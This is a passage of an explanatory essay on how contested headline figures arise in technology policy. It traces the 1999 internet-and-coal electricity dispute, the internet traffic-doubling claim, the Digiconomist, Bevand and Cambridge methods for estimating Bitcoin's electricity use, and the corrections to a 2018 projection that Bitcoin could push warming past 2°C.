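# Contested Headline Numbers in Technology Policy: Bitcoin's Electricity Use and AI's Risks, Compute and Timelines

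## What is a headline number, and why are new digital technologies so hard to measure?

A headline number is a single figure that stands for a whole issue in public debate. Since about 2017, journalists and legislators have discussed Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs on a worldwide network of competing computers, largely in terms of how much electricity it uses. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) involve a wider set of figures: the electricity that data centres draw, the chance that AI causes human extinction, the amount of computing used to train a model, and the year in which machines will match people at some task. Outsiders cannot measure any of these directly, so they have to be estimated from assumptions. A careful estimate includes both a best guess (the central value) and a range (the lowest and highest values the estimators think possible), but people usually quote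 the best guess without the range or the method.

### Four kinds of figure

Figures that look alike in a newspaper can make quite different sorts of claim, and the evidence that would count against them differs too.

A present quantity, such as the electricity Bitcoin's computers use this year, has a true value even if nobody knows it. Metering a good sample of the machines could show that an estimate is wrong. Cruder checks can also rule out an estimate, for example if it puts Bitcoin's use in a region above what the region's power stations generate.

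A projection estimates the same sort of quantity at a later date. Waiting for the outcome is little use to an official who must decide now. Analysts can test a projection sooner by working out what else would have to happen for it to come true and by checking whether the trend behind it is continuing. Forecasters often attach a condition, such as "if growth continues", so when a projection proves wrong they can reply that the condition did not hold.

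A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number, such as a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. If no catastrophe happens by then, neither a 10% forecast nor a 1% forecast will have been proved wrong. Critics can test a forecaster's long record by checking whether about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happened. Nobody can build such a record for human extinction, so critics have to examine the reasoning behind a forecast and the forecaster's results on other questions.

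Lawmakers set legal thresholds, such as the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on an AI developer. Because a threshold does not describe anything, it cannot be false, but it can be set at the wrong level. Evidence of that would be harmless systems above the threshold, dangerous systems below it, or developers who easily stay under it.

### Power, energy, guesses and operations

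Reporters often confuse units of power with units of energy. A watt measures power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. A terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours, measures energy, the amount of electricity a machine uses over a period. A site that draws a constant 1 GW for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

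The confusion has practical consequences. Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, spent years measuring the electricity that computers use. In *Sorry, Wrong Number* (2002), Koomey, Calwell and colleagues examined the rule of thumb that one megawatt serves 1,000 homes, which officials gave reporters during California's power crisis. A megawatt served about 1,200 Californian homes at average consumption and about 600 at peak times.

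Bitcoin's electricity use comes from proof of work, the method by which its computers compete to add records to a ledger that no bank keeps. As the International Energy Agency (IEA) explains in *Bitcoin energy use*, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle, which they can do only by trial and error. Each guess is a hash, and the hashrate is the number of guesses all the machines make per second. The winner adds the next block of transactions and collects new bitcoins and fees. As the hashrate rises, the network makes the puzzle harder so that a block still appears about every ten minutes. Extra machines therefore make more guesses and use more electricity without adding blocks.

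Anyone can infer Bitcoin's hashrate, the number of guesses its miners make per second, from public data. Converting it to power means multiplying it by the energy each guess takes, which depends on the machines in use, and no public record lists them. By 2019 the latest mining chips were about a million times more energy-efficient than the processors of 2009, so estimates depend heavily on the assumed mix of machines. Published estimates at that time ranged from roughly 20 to 80 TWh a year.

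The common unit for AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model. It is an amount, like a TWh, whereas a chip's speed in FLOP per second is a rate, like a GW. A chip that performs a million billion (10^15) operations a second performs 8.64 × 10^19 in a day.

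### Why outsiders cannot simply measure

In the 1990s the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, published full statistics on long-distance calls, including the roughly 40 billion minutes of interstate calls that carriers handled each month. No such record existed for internet traffic. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), the AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate the total from partial data because carriers did not share their data. They found that about 1,200 terabytes a month passed through the public exchange points where networks meet. They guessed that half of all traffic never left one company's network and that 40% of the rest crossed private links. That left 30% for the public points, which implied a total of about 4,000 terabytes a month.

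Internet traffic was once easy to measure. Odlyzko recalled in *Internet growth* that the National Science Foundation funded the US backbone and kept instruments on it until the end of 1994. Private operators then took over, and CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, reported that there had been no real data since 1995.

Bitcoin miners are even harder to track. Koomey pointed out in *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use* (2018) that the firms that track ordinary servers did not track custom mining machines, so analysts knew almost nothing about where miners put them or how they cooled them. The equipment also changes quickly. Miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips in late 2010, to reprogrammable chips in mid-2011 and to purpose-built chips a year later. Miners are scrapping the machines in one year's inventory by the next, which is why Koomey wants every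 Bitcoin figure to state the exact day it applies to.

Government statisticians use categories older than the technology. Around 2000, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported the electricity that personal computers used in commercial buildings but classed servers and network equipment as "other", a category that came to more than 300 TWh a year. Mark Mills, a consultant, told Congress that much of the internet's consumption was hidden there. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, replied that just under two-thirds of "other" was an accounting correction to make two sets of government totals agree. That left roughly 100 TWh for computers, medical equipment, cash machines and service stations together.

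### The internet and the coal plant

Mills published his estimate in May 1999, in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a coal-industry body. He and Peter Huber then summarised it in the business magazine Forbes under the title "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the quarrel that followed between Mills and Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency.

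For each of eight categories of equipment, Mills multiplied the number of devices by the power each used and the hours of use. His estimate for the internet was 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity. Adding computers outside the network raised the share to about 13%. Huber and Mills then called it "reasonable to project" that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

Mills multiplied correctly but used unsound inputs. In December 1999, the Berkeley memo *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* replaced his assumptions with measured values where available, which cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. A fuller Berkeley study in June 2000 covered all office and network equipment.

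| Quantity | Huber and Mills | Koomey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PC with its peripherals, in use | 1,000 W | about 200 W |
| Network router | 1,000 W | 40 W or less for the vast majority |
| Internet's share of US electricity | 8% | about 1% |
| All computing equipment's share | 13% | about 3% |

According to Koomey and colleagues, Mills reached the 13% by adding five percentage points to his internet figure after misreading an article that Koomey had co-written in 1996.

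Mills defended himself before a House subcommittee in February 2000, describing his approach as a ballpark method, like judging the size of a stadium crowd from the hot dogs and soft drinks. He had made a better argument in his e-mails to Lovins, where he noted that a 1995 government survey put computers in commercial buildings at 4% of national supply, fairly close to his own model's 6% for all computers that year. But a rise from 6% in 1995 to 13% in 1999 is hard to reconcile with the national totals. The head of the EIA told the same hearing that electricity sales had grown by only 2.1% a year since 1995, slower than in the previous decade. If the 6% and the 13% cover the same equipment, computers accounted for more than nine-tenths of the growth in US electricity use over those four years, during an economic boom.

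The projection was even weaker, and analysts could see this without waiting ten years. Koomey and colleagues compared it with the government's forecast of total electricity demand for 2010. For computing to reach half of that total, all other uses of electricity would have had to shrink by about a third while the number of households rose by 12% and industrial output by 32%. Mills had published no equipment-by-equipment forecast to make this plausible. US data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010, according to Trellis' profile *Jonathan Koomey*. Data centres are only part of computing, but that share is far too small for computing as a whole to have reached half.

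### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

Internet traffic had its own headline number in 1998, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated that "traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days". The same page acknowledged that reliable statistics were hard to find. As TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003) pointed out, the footnote for the claim cited a telephone interview with someone at the market-research firm JD Power. Later, the report credited the estimate to UUNET, a company that ran one of the largest backbones. The Associated Press reported the claim as something "the government said", which gave a company's remark official standing.

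Traffic had briefly grown that fast, rising about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996. But within months of the Commerce report, Coffman and Odlyzko showed that growth had since dropped back to about 100% a year, whereas doubling every 100 days means more than 1,000% a year. Odlyzko later calculated that if the popular version of the claim, a doubling every three months, had held from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, traffic would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Each of 500 million users would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, at a time when most people connected through modems that could carry 28,000 at best.

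The original speakers may have meant something narrower. In *off-topic*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) said that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing their own network's capacity, not its traffic.

Investors heard the broader claim. In 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 cited the doubling to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand. Odlyzko (2002) estimated in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that US long-distance fibre capacity grew around 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew roughly fourfold. The traffic claim was not the only cause of that glut. Carriers laid about five times as much fibre, and the rest of the growth came from better equipment that let each strand carry a hundred times more. Still, even a fivefold increase was a lot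 to build when traffic had stopped growing at the claimed rate by 1997, and Koomey puts the waste in the billions of dollars.

### What officials do with a figure

Whether a wrong number does harm depends on what people use it for. Carol Weiss, who studied how the US government used social research, argued in 1977 that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem, according to *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*. Weiss (1979) distinguished seven senses of "use" in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, though later scholars commonly work with three.

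Landry's *Climbing the Ladder* defines instrumental use, the kind most people imagine, as a study leading someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In conceptual use, a study changes how officials see a problem without leading to a particular decision. Symbolic use means citing a figure to justify a position the official holds for other reasons.

People used the 1999 figures mainly for the last two purposes. Mills testified at a House hearing on the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, and used his estimate to argue that limits on coal would conflict with the digital economy. This gave people who already opposed the treaty a reason to cite. It also led others to see computing as an energy problem, which few had done before. The closest thing to instrumental use was in business, where Koomey knew of a large maker of power generators that considered changing its strategy in autumn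 2000 but became more cautious after a short explanation of the measured data. The correction worked because the company's decision depended on the number, whereas a better figure changes little when people use it only to support a position they already hold.

Corrections also tend to come late. In his 2018 essay on Bitcoin, Koomey cited Brandolini's law, a software developer's quip that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. He added that in fast-changing fields such as information technology, refutations lag further behind claims than they do elsewhere. His own experience bears this out. The Berkeley memo appeared just over six months after the Forbes article. Over the following year, five investment banks repeated the Forbes figures with little or no mention that they were disputed. In April 2001 a trade magazine editorial attributed a similar figure to the EIA,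 whose head had told Congress that Mills was wrong. In May 2002 a Newsweek editorial put the share for making and running computers at 15%. Mills returned in 2013 with *The Cloud Begins with Coal*, which the National Mining Association and a coal-power lobby sponsored.

Koomey's studies of US data centres took teams of scientists and hundreds of thousands of dollars. When he wrote about Bitcoin in October 2018, nobody had funded a comparable study of its electricity use, and he and a colleague had just received a small grant to begin the work.

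## How do researchers estimate Bitcoin's electricity use, and why do they disagree?

By October 2018, when Koomey and his colleague had their grant, Alex de Vries and Marc Bevand had been arguing about Bitcoin's electricity use for twenty months, mostly in the comments under a blog. De Vries, an economist in the Netherlands, ran the website Digiconomist and its Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index, which gave a new figure every day. Bevand, who had mined bitcoin and founded a mining-hardware company, thought the index was far too high and published his own estimate. *Estimating Bitcoin Electricity Use* (Koomey 2019) found that almost all the estimates in the media before late 2018 relied heavily or wholly on Digiconomist.

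### Two figures for one day

On 11 January 2018, de Vries's Digiconomist index stood at 40.24 TWh a year. In *Serious faults in Digiconomist's Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*, Bevand's best guess for that day was 18.40 TWh a year, with a range of 14.19 to 27.47. Even his upper bound was about a third below the index.

De Vries works from money. His revenue-based estimate needs one line:

electricity (kWh) = miners' revenue × share spent on power ÷ price of power per kWh

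He assumed that miners spend 60% of their revenue on electricity and pay $0.05 per kWh. At that price, 40.24 billion kWh cost about $2.0 billion, which is 60% of about $3.4 billion in long-run average revenue. Bitcoin was then trading at roughly $14,000, so the 657,000 new bitcoins that miners collected in a year were worth over $9 billion.

Bevand's hardware-based estimate, in *Electricity consumption of Bitcoin*, multiplies the hashrate by the energy each guess takes. In January 2018 the network made 16.2 exahashes (16.2 billion billion guesses) a second. Bevand estimated that the average machine used 130 joules per terahash (J/TH), where a joule is one watt for one second and a terahash is a trillion guesses. Multiplying the two gives 2.1 GW, or 18.4 TWh over a year.

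Each figure can be restated in the other man's terms, which shows how far apart they were.

| Estimate for 11 January 2018 | TWh a year | Average energy per terahash | Share of the $3.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bevand, lowest | 14.19 | 100 J | 21% |
| Bevand, best guess | 18.40 | 130 J | 27% |
| Bevand, highest | 27.47 | 194 J | 41% |
| Digiconomist | 40.24 | 284 J | 60% |

An average of 284 J/TH is hard to believe. When de Vries later published a table of ten recent mining machines, the least efficient was the Antminer S7, at 273 J/TH. Allowing a tenth for cooling lowers the average to about 258 J/TH, which is still about as inefficient as the second-worst machine on his list. The hashrate had also grown fivefold in under eleven months, so most of the machines were probably new.

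### Where the 60% comes from

In *Bitcoin's Growing Energy Problem*, published in the energy journal *Joule* in May 2018, de Vries began with an argument by Adam Hayes, who had modelled Bitcoin's cost of production. In a competitive market, miners keep adding machines as long as another unit of mining earns more than it costs, which pushes total cost up towards total revenue. Hayes counted only electricity as a cost, because a miner who has already bought a machine cannot get the money back by switching it off. De Vries thought this was too simple because miners consider the price of new machines in the long run, so he tried to work out how costs divide between hardware and electricity.

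De Vries estimated electricity's share of a mining machine's total cost using the Antminer S9, the main product of Bitmain, the largest manufacturer. Bitcoin developer Jimmy Song had estimated that an S9 cost about $500 to make. The machine drew 1,372 watts, so over two years it would use about 24,000 kWh, which would cost $1,202 at 5 cents per kWh. Electricity would then make up 71% of the total cost. The share was 64% for a life of eighteen months and 55% for one year. De Vries settled on 60%.

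On 16 March 2018 miners earned $15.34 million (1,837 coins at an average of $8,351). At 5 cents per kWh, sixty per cent of that would buy 184 million kWh a day, or a constant 7.67 GW. De Vries presented this as the level towards which consumption would move. His only estimate of current consumption was a minimum of 2.55 GW, which assumed that every machine on the network was an S9.

To check that miners could reach the higher level, he looked at chip orders. Morgan Stanley analysts believed that Bitmain was buying 15,000 to 20,000 silicon wafers a month. At the upper figure and 27 machines per wafer, Bitmain could build about 6.5 million S9s a year, which together would draw 8.92 GW. That would be enough machines, but whether miners would want them depended on the price of bitcoin.

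### How the Cambridge index works

In July 2019 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, launched a rival, the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index (CBECI). The centre's researchers adopted Bevand's approach and consulted him on the design. The centre repeats the calculation every day and describes it in its *Methodology*.

The researchers keep a list of more than 100 mining machines with the energy each uses per terahash, and correct the manufacturers' figures with the help of experts. They then ask which of these machines would at least cover their electricity bill that day. The break-even efficiency is:

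threshold (J/TH) = miners' daily revenue ÷ (86,400 × hashrate in TH/s × price of power per joule)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A machine that needs more joules per terahash than the threshold loses money, and the researchers assume its owner switches it off. Because miners do not react to every unprofitable day, the centre averages the threshold over 14 days.

Suppose the network makes 200 exahashes a second (200 million TH/s), miners earn $24 million a day and power costs 5 cents per kWh. The threshold is then 100 J/TH. If the list has only five models, which use 20, 30, 52, 98 and 120 J/TH, all but the last pass.

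The centre next computes three totals, each with the same formula:

power (watts) = hashrate (TH/s) × energy per terahash (J/TH) × overhead

The overhead (power usage effectiveness) is a site's total electricity use divided by the computers' use, so it includes cooling and similar loads. For the floor, the researchers assume that every miner uses the most efficient machine on the list (20 J/TH) with an overhead of 1.01. For the ceiling, they assume that every miner uses the least efficient machine that still breaks even (98 J/TH) with an overhead of 1.20. For the best guess, they assume a mixture of the profitable machines with an overhead of 1.10. If each of the four models does an equal share of the work, the average is 50 J/TH. Multiplying 200 million TH/s × 50 J/TH × 1.10 gives 11 GW, or about 96 TWh a year.

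The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Average J/TH | Overhead | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 50 | 1.10 | 96 |
| Floor | 20 | 1.01 | 35 |
| Ceiling | 98 | 1.20 | 206 |
| Best guess, minimal cooling | 50 | 1.01 | 88 |
| Best guess, heavier cooling | 50 | 1.20 | 105 |
| Power at 4 cents per kWh | 64 | 1.10 | 123 |
| Power at 6 cents per kWh | 34 | 1.10 | 66 |
| Newer models given more weight | 36 | 1.10 | 70 |

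The mixture of machines affects the estimate most. Within Cambridge's limits, cooling changes it by less than a tenth in either direction. A one-cent change in the power price changes it by about 30%, but only by changing which machines stay on. At 4 cents the fifth model becomes profitable and raises the average, and at 6 cents the fourth stops being profitable. The real list is much longer, so the jumps would be less abrupt, but the researchers still warn that a different power price can change their result substantially. Visitors to the website can enter their own price.

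The last row follows a rule that Cambridge adopted in August 2023, after evidence that its index had periodically overestimated consumption (Neumueller, 2023, *Bitcoin electricity consumption*). A hardware model now enters the calculation two months after its release with a weight of 1 and loses 0.2 a year until it reaches zero. In the example, the four profitable models have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the weighting alone lowers the estimate by more than a quarter.

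A revenue-based estimate for the same imaginary network would be 105 TWh a year, assuming miners earn $24 million a day, spend 60% of it on electricity and pay 5 cents per kWh. The estimate is inversely proportional to the power price, rising to 131 TWh at 4 cents and falling to 88 TWh at 6 cents. Halving the share of revenue spent on electricity halves the estimate.

De Vries, Bevand and Cambridge all assume that miners pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. De Vries started from the 4 cents Bitmain paid at its Inner Mongolia site, Bevand took half the world average, and the Cambridge researchers relied on conversations with miners. Because all three use the same price, agreement between their estimates is not evidence that the price is right.

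### What share do miners really spend on power?

Bevand objected mainly to the 60% figure for electricity's share of mining revenue. He modelled ten machines released since 2014, using actual bitcoin prices and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and added up what each had earned and spent on power by March 2018. Electricity's share of revenue ranged from 6.3% to 38.6%. For the S9, which he estimated had 70 to 80% of the market, it was 12.3%.

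He also disputed the $500 hardware cost. Most miners bought their S9s from Bitmain for about $1,060 to $2,320. He calculated that at $2,000 a machine, the power share in de Vries's estimate falls from 60–70% to 27–37%. De Vries's estimate also assumes no profit, even though the hashrate was growing quickly because mining was very profitable.

De Vries answered that Bevand was describing a boom, while his own estimate described where the boom would end. Suppose Bitmain asks $2,300 for a machine that will use $1,200 of electricity. Buyers who expect it to earn less than $3,500 will refuse, but Bitmain, which makes the machine for $500, can still profit by cutting the price or running the machine itself. On this view, competition pushes the hardware price down towards the cost of production, and the share of revenue spent on electricity rises. In March 2018 he insisted that the 60% had always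 been a target. At that point his index put electricity at $2.6 billion, or 28% of the $9.4 billion in revenue.

Bevand's own data partly support him, since machines do drift towards the break-even point as they age. Electricity took 15% of the Antminer S5's revenue on its first day in December 2014, 37% after thirteen months, and 80% in July 2016, when the network halved the reward for each block. Bevand's figures for electricity's share of lifetime revenue are also probably lower than miners would see when bitcoin's price is steadier. Most of the models on his list had not reached the end of their lives, and they had just earned money through a year in which the price rose about 25-fold.

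But old machines make few of the guesses. Bevand gave the example of a network where 80% of the guesses come from machines whose power costs 20% of their revenue, and the rest from machines whose power costs 80%. The network's average is then 32%, not the 50% you get by counting both groups equally. And if bitcoin's price keeps jumping, the market may never get near de Vries's target. Between March and December 2017, the share of an S9's daily revenue that went to power fell from 20% to 5%, because miners could not install machines as fast as the price rose.

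The index's figure for the share of mining revenue spent on electricity has changed repeatedly. De Vries first assumed 100%, then 65%, and from about spring 2017, 60%. In January 2019, after the price had collapsed, he estimated in Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index* that miners were spending all of their $2.3 billion in revenue on power. He explained that owners keep machines running until the electricity costs more than the bitcoins bring in. The same page put the share at 31% two years later, and at 36% in a version from after November 2023. Because the current share can be anywhere between 28% and 100%, estimating today's electricity use takes another step beyond the 60% target.

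### The averaging window and the frozen number

That step was averaging revenue over a past period, which de Vries did to allow for the months miners need to buy and install equipment. Bevand accepted the principle and thought the 60-day window used until May 2017 was fine. De Vries then lengthened the window in stages to 120, 150, 200, about 300 and, by March 2018, 439 days.

Because bitcoin's price had been rising, a longer window included more of the earlier, lower prices. On 14 March 2018 the 60-day average price was $10,300 and the 439-day average was $5,100. The choice of window therefore halved the estimate, and for part of this time the website did not disclose which window it used. De Vries replied that the window lengthened by rule as the price became more volatile, and that outsiders had enough information to approximate his result. The formula he emailed to Bevand did not define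 its main terms. When Bevand asked for the dates of the changes, de Vries said he would have to search thousands of old versions of the page.

From 31 July to 18 November 2018, the index stayed at exactly 73.12146138 TWh a year, while the price of bitcoin, according to Koomey, varied by more than 40%. The index returned to the same number on 17 July 2019 and was still there in January 2020. On 1 October 2019, de Vries removed a smaller currency, Bitcoin Cash, from the total. This should have lowered the figure by about 3%, but it did not change. He told Bevand that he sometimes "adjusts things manually".

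This is the most damaging of Bevand's findings because it doesn't depend on any view about mining economics. An estimate based on crude assumptions can still be useful if readers can rerun it with better ones, but nobody could rerun this one. The Cambridge researchers have revised their past estimates too. In July 2021 they added data on how many old Bitmain machines were running, and in May 2022 they removed it. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log* dates and explains each revision, and the centre keeps earlier estimates available.

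Bevand later disclosed that he had reviewed de Vries's 2018 paper for Joule and had asked him to make clear that the method could estimate only future consumption. De Vries wrote in the paper that knowing where consumption was heading did not establish its current level. But on the day the paper came out, his website listed Bitcoin's current consumption as 67.1 TWh a year, or 7.66 GW, almost the same as the 7.67 GW that the paper gave as a possible future level. Journalists who used the website's figure had no reason to suspect that the paper treated nearly the same number as a future possibility.

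De Vries considered the matter settled when Cambridge launched its index, writing that it was mostly in "perfect agreement" with his own Digiconomist index. Bevand compared the two day by day and found that Digiconomist's estimates were higher by 39% on average from February 2017 to July 2019, and by 51% in 2018.

Neither critic was disinterested. Bevand had spent more than $250,000 on mining equipment. Koomey judged Bevand's estimates more trustworthy in 2019, but he wrote with a grant from Coin Center, a group that lobbies for open cryptocurrency networks, and Bevand was one of his reviewers. Readers can still check their case, because Bevand published his data and the arithmetic is simple. Koomey had pointed out in 2018 that neither man used much field data from real mining sites. The two series both showed roughly fourfold growth between February 2017 and January 2018, but they disagreed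 about the level of electricity use.

### Can hardware-based estimates be too low?

De Vries also raised objections, some of them good. It is hard to tell from the hashrate how many old machines are running, and old machines use far more power for each guess. He pointed out that 50 petahashes a second (50,000 TH/s) from the old Antminer S2 use as much power as 500 from the S9. Whether the S2s are running depends on what their owners pay for power. At 2 cents per kWh, a machine can break even while using two and a half times as much electricity per guess as it could at 5 cents, so machines that an analyst has assumed to be switched off may still be running. De Vries therefore accepted Bevand's lower bound as valid, but not his upper bound.

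De Vries had said that cheaper power would bring back one discontinued chip, the A3222, and add 10% to the upper bound. Bevand used production figures from the manufacturer, Canaan, to calculate that it would add 1.6%. When he raised the assumed energy use of all the machines from before 2015 by 35%, his upper bound rose by 7%. These calculations are convincing for early 2017, the period they cover, but they depend on knowing how many machines each manufacturer made, and only Canaan had given Bevand numbers.

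Cooling makes the hardware method more uncertain than the Cambridge range suggests. Bevand left cooling out of his best guess because miners he knew put their overhead at about 1.05. De Vries examined a Bitmain site in Inner Mongolia that journalists had visited in 2017. He expected it to draw 32 MW based on the number of machines, but the reporters gave 33 MW in one account and 40 MW in another, so the overhead was between 1.04 and 1.25. The IEA used data from Chinese mining facilities where cooling and other extras took 30% of all electricity, an overhead of about 1.42. That raised its estimate for 2018 from 31 to about 45 TWh. In the example above, an overhead of 1.42 would give 124 TWh instead of 96. There are too few measurements to tell which of these sites was typical.

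De Vries made his fullest argument in a later paper. *Bitcoin's energy consumption is underestimated* (2020) found that in 2019, when the profitability of mining peaked, miners mainly used older generations of machines, which were cheaper and easier to get. High profits allowed them to use inefficient equipment and poor locations. Power prices also vary by season and region, which a fixed price cannot reflect. In Sichuan, a Chinese province with many dams, generating capacity in the wet season is three times that of the dry season. De Vries concluded that common methods underestimate consumption when the industry is growing. He put Bitcoin's consumption on 30 September 2019 at 87.1 TWh, which he called conservative, while his own index showed 73.12 TWh that day.

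The Cambridge researchers later concluded the opposite, that their model had given old machines too much weight, especially during the 2021 boom, when mining was very profitable. Both findings could be true of the years they cover, since a shortage of new machines in one boom need not recur in the next.

Other errors affect the estimate in different ways. Cambridge leaves out maintenance costs, which makes old machines look worth running for longer than they are and raises its upper bound. It may also miss new machines that manufacturers run before selling them, which would make the estimate too high. Owners can also run their machines faster or slower than the factory setting, with an unknown effect on the total.

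### Electricity per transaction

De Vries's most quotable figures divide Bitcoin's electricity use by the number of payments it records. In 2018, with about 200,000 transactions a day, he estimated at least 300 kWh per transaction, and possibly more than 900 kWh by the end of the year. In January 2021 his website, Digiconomist, put the figure at 628 kWh, as much as an average American household uses in three weeks. A later version of the page put it at 1,018 kWh. The site compares these figures with the tiny amount of electricity a Visa payment needs.

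The division is correct, but it can mislead readers into thinking that one more payment uses that much more electricity. The network keeps blocks about ten minutes apart however many payments are waiting, so an almost empty block takes as many guesses as a full one. The IEA therefore considers per-transaction comparisons meaningless for proof-of-work systems. The later Digiconomist page gives 167.55 TWh a year and 1,018 kWh per transaction, which implies about 165 million transactions a year. De Vries puts the network's limit at around 220 million a year. If users filled that capacity, the figure would drop to about 760 kWh per transaction, but miners would use no more electricity.

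De Vries defends the per-transaction figure by arguing that Bitcoin's limited capacity is itself the problem. Bitcoin can handle only about seven transactions a second, while its electricity use has no cap and follows the price of the coin. The average therefore shows how poorly the system would serve as a mass payment network. It does not work as a basis for forecasts, though, because more payments do not bring more consumption. Mora and colleagues' much-reported 2018 paper on Bitcoin and global warming nevertheless based its forecast on projected usage.

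Payments do affect consumption in one way, through the fees that users add to miners' income. On 16 March 2018, fees made up 37 of the 1,837 coins that miners earned, or 2%. In de Vries's model, miners spend 60% of their income on electricity at 5 cents per kWh. At that rate, the fees would buy about 3.7 million kWh a day, or roughly 18 kWh for each of the 200,000 transactions. Dividing the whole 7.67 GW among the transactions gives 920 kWh each. The fee share varies, and de Vries estimated it at about 18% of miners' income on one day in June 2017.

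## Which Bitcoin estimates and projections held up when they were checked?

The most heavily criticised projection about Bitcoin started from an average per transaction. In a short 2018 paper in Nature Climate Change, Camilo Mora and colleagues at the University of Hawaii argued that Bitcoin alone could produce enough carbon dioxide to push global warming past 2°C in less than three decades. The projection assumed that people would take up Bitcoin as fast as they had taken up other widely used technologies. Governments had promised in the 2015 Paris Agreement to keep warming well below 2°C.

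### From payments to the climate

Mora and colleagues first estimated Bitcoin's electricity use and emissions for 2017. For each block mined that year, they picked one of 62 mining machines at random, each with an equal chance, and calculated the electricity the block would have needed if miners had used only that model. The total for the year was 114 TWh. They divided this electricity among countries and applied the carbon intensity of each country's power grid, which gave 69 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). Bitcoin users made about 104 million transactions that year, so the average per transaction was roughly 1,100 kWh and 0.66 tonnes.

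To project transactions, they took the adoption histories of 40 technologies, among them electric power and payment cards, and supposed that Bitcoin would spread through the world's cashless payments along a fast, a median or a slow curve. Emissions then followed from one multiplication:

emissions in a year = transactions that year × 0.66 tonnes

They held the 0.66 tonnes constant for a century. In effect, they assumed that mining machines would never get more efficient and power grids would never get cleaner.

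The table shows how many transactions each scenario assumed in an early year, and how much electricity that number implies at the 2017 average.

| Scenario | Transactions a year | Increase over 2017 | Implied electricity, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 78 billion by 2019 | 750-fold | 85,500 |
| Median | 11 billion by 2020 | 108-fold | 12,100 |
| Slow | 8 billion by 2023 | 76-fold | 8,800 |

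In the fast scenario, Bitcoin would have used more than three times as much electricity in 2019 as the whole world used in 2024, which was about 25,600 TWh. The slow scenario also fails, because Cambridge's later figures put Bitcoin's consumption in mid-2023 at about 118 TWh a year, roughly one seventy-fifth of what that scenario implies. Even the slow scenario needs about 36 times the network's yearly capacity, so Bitcoin could not have recorded the payments in either case.

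### Three replies and a defence

Nature Climate Change published three replies to the original paper on 28 August 2019. Nicolas Houy, an economist in Lyon, had submitted his on 2 November 2018, within days of the paper's publication, so the correction took almost ten months to reach readers.

Houy asked whether miners would have run the machines on Mora's list. At 2017 prices, 14 of the 62 models would have lost money more than 99% of the time, and only 12 would have made money all year. Miners using Mora's mixture would have earned $3.4 billion and spent $6.4 billion on electricity. When Houy removed the machines that were unprofitable at each block, emissions for 2017 fell to 15.5 million tonnes, so Mora and colleagues had overstated them by a factor of 4.5. His estimates ranged from 2.9 million tonnes if miners used only the cleanest profitable machines to 35.1 million, about half of Mora's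 figure, if they used only the dirtiest.

Eric Masanet, an engineer then at Northwestern University, rebuilt the whole model with Koomey and four others. Removing the unprofitable machines cut Bitcoin's electricity use in 2017 from 114 to 28 TWh. With more recent power grid data as well, emissions came to 15.7 million tonnes. This nearly matches Houy's result, but both teams were repairing the same model, so the agreement is weak evidence that the repaired figure is right. The figure is probably still too high, because Bevand's upper bound on electricity use for January 2018, when the network was larger than in almost all of 2017, was 27.47 TWh.

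Masanet and colleagues had a more basic objection to the projection. Mora's team calculated 2017 consumption from the difficulty of the mining puzzle, which determines electricity use, but projected later years from the number of transactions, which does not, and gave no reason for the switch. The team also misread some of the adoption histories. It dated the first use of electric power to 1908, when 10% of American homes already had it, although Thomas Edison had begun selling it in Manhattan in 1882. Leaving out the slow early decades makes a technology's spread look much faster than it was. Masanet and colleagues corrected these errors one at a time, which lowered the projected emissions, but they still concluded that the design was too flawed to be fixed by corrections.

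Lars Dittmar and Aaron Praktiknjo wrote the third reply. In their later review of the field, *Promoting rigor in blockchain energy and environmental footprint research*, Sai and Vranken (2023) cited all three replies in criticizing the decision to hold the efficiency of mining machines constant for a hundred years.

Mora and colleagues answered that they had offered a "what if" scenario, not a forecast. Their abstract partly supports them, because it includes the condition about adoption. But they left that condition out of the title, "Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C." Readers who saw only the title could not know that the claim depended on at least a 76-fold rise in payments within six years.

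The defence is weak even for readers who saw the condition. Billions of Bitcoin payments a year would not produce the projected emissions, because extra payments hardly change how much electricity miners use. The figure for 2017 was an estimate for a past year, not a hypothetical, and it was several times too high.

### Cambridge corrects its own index

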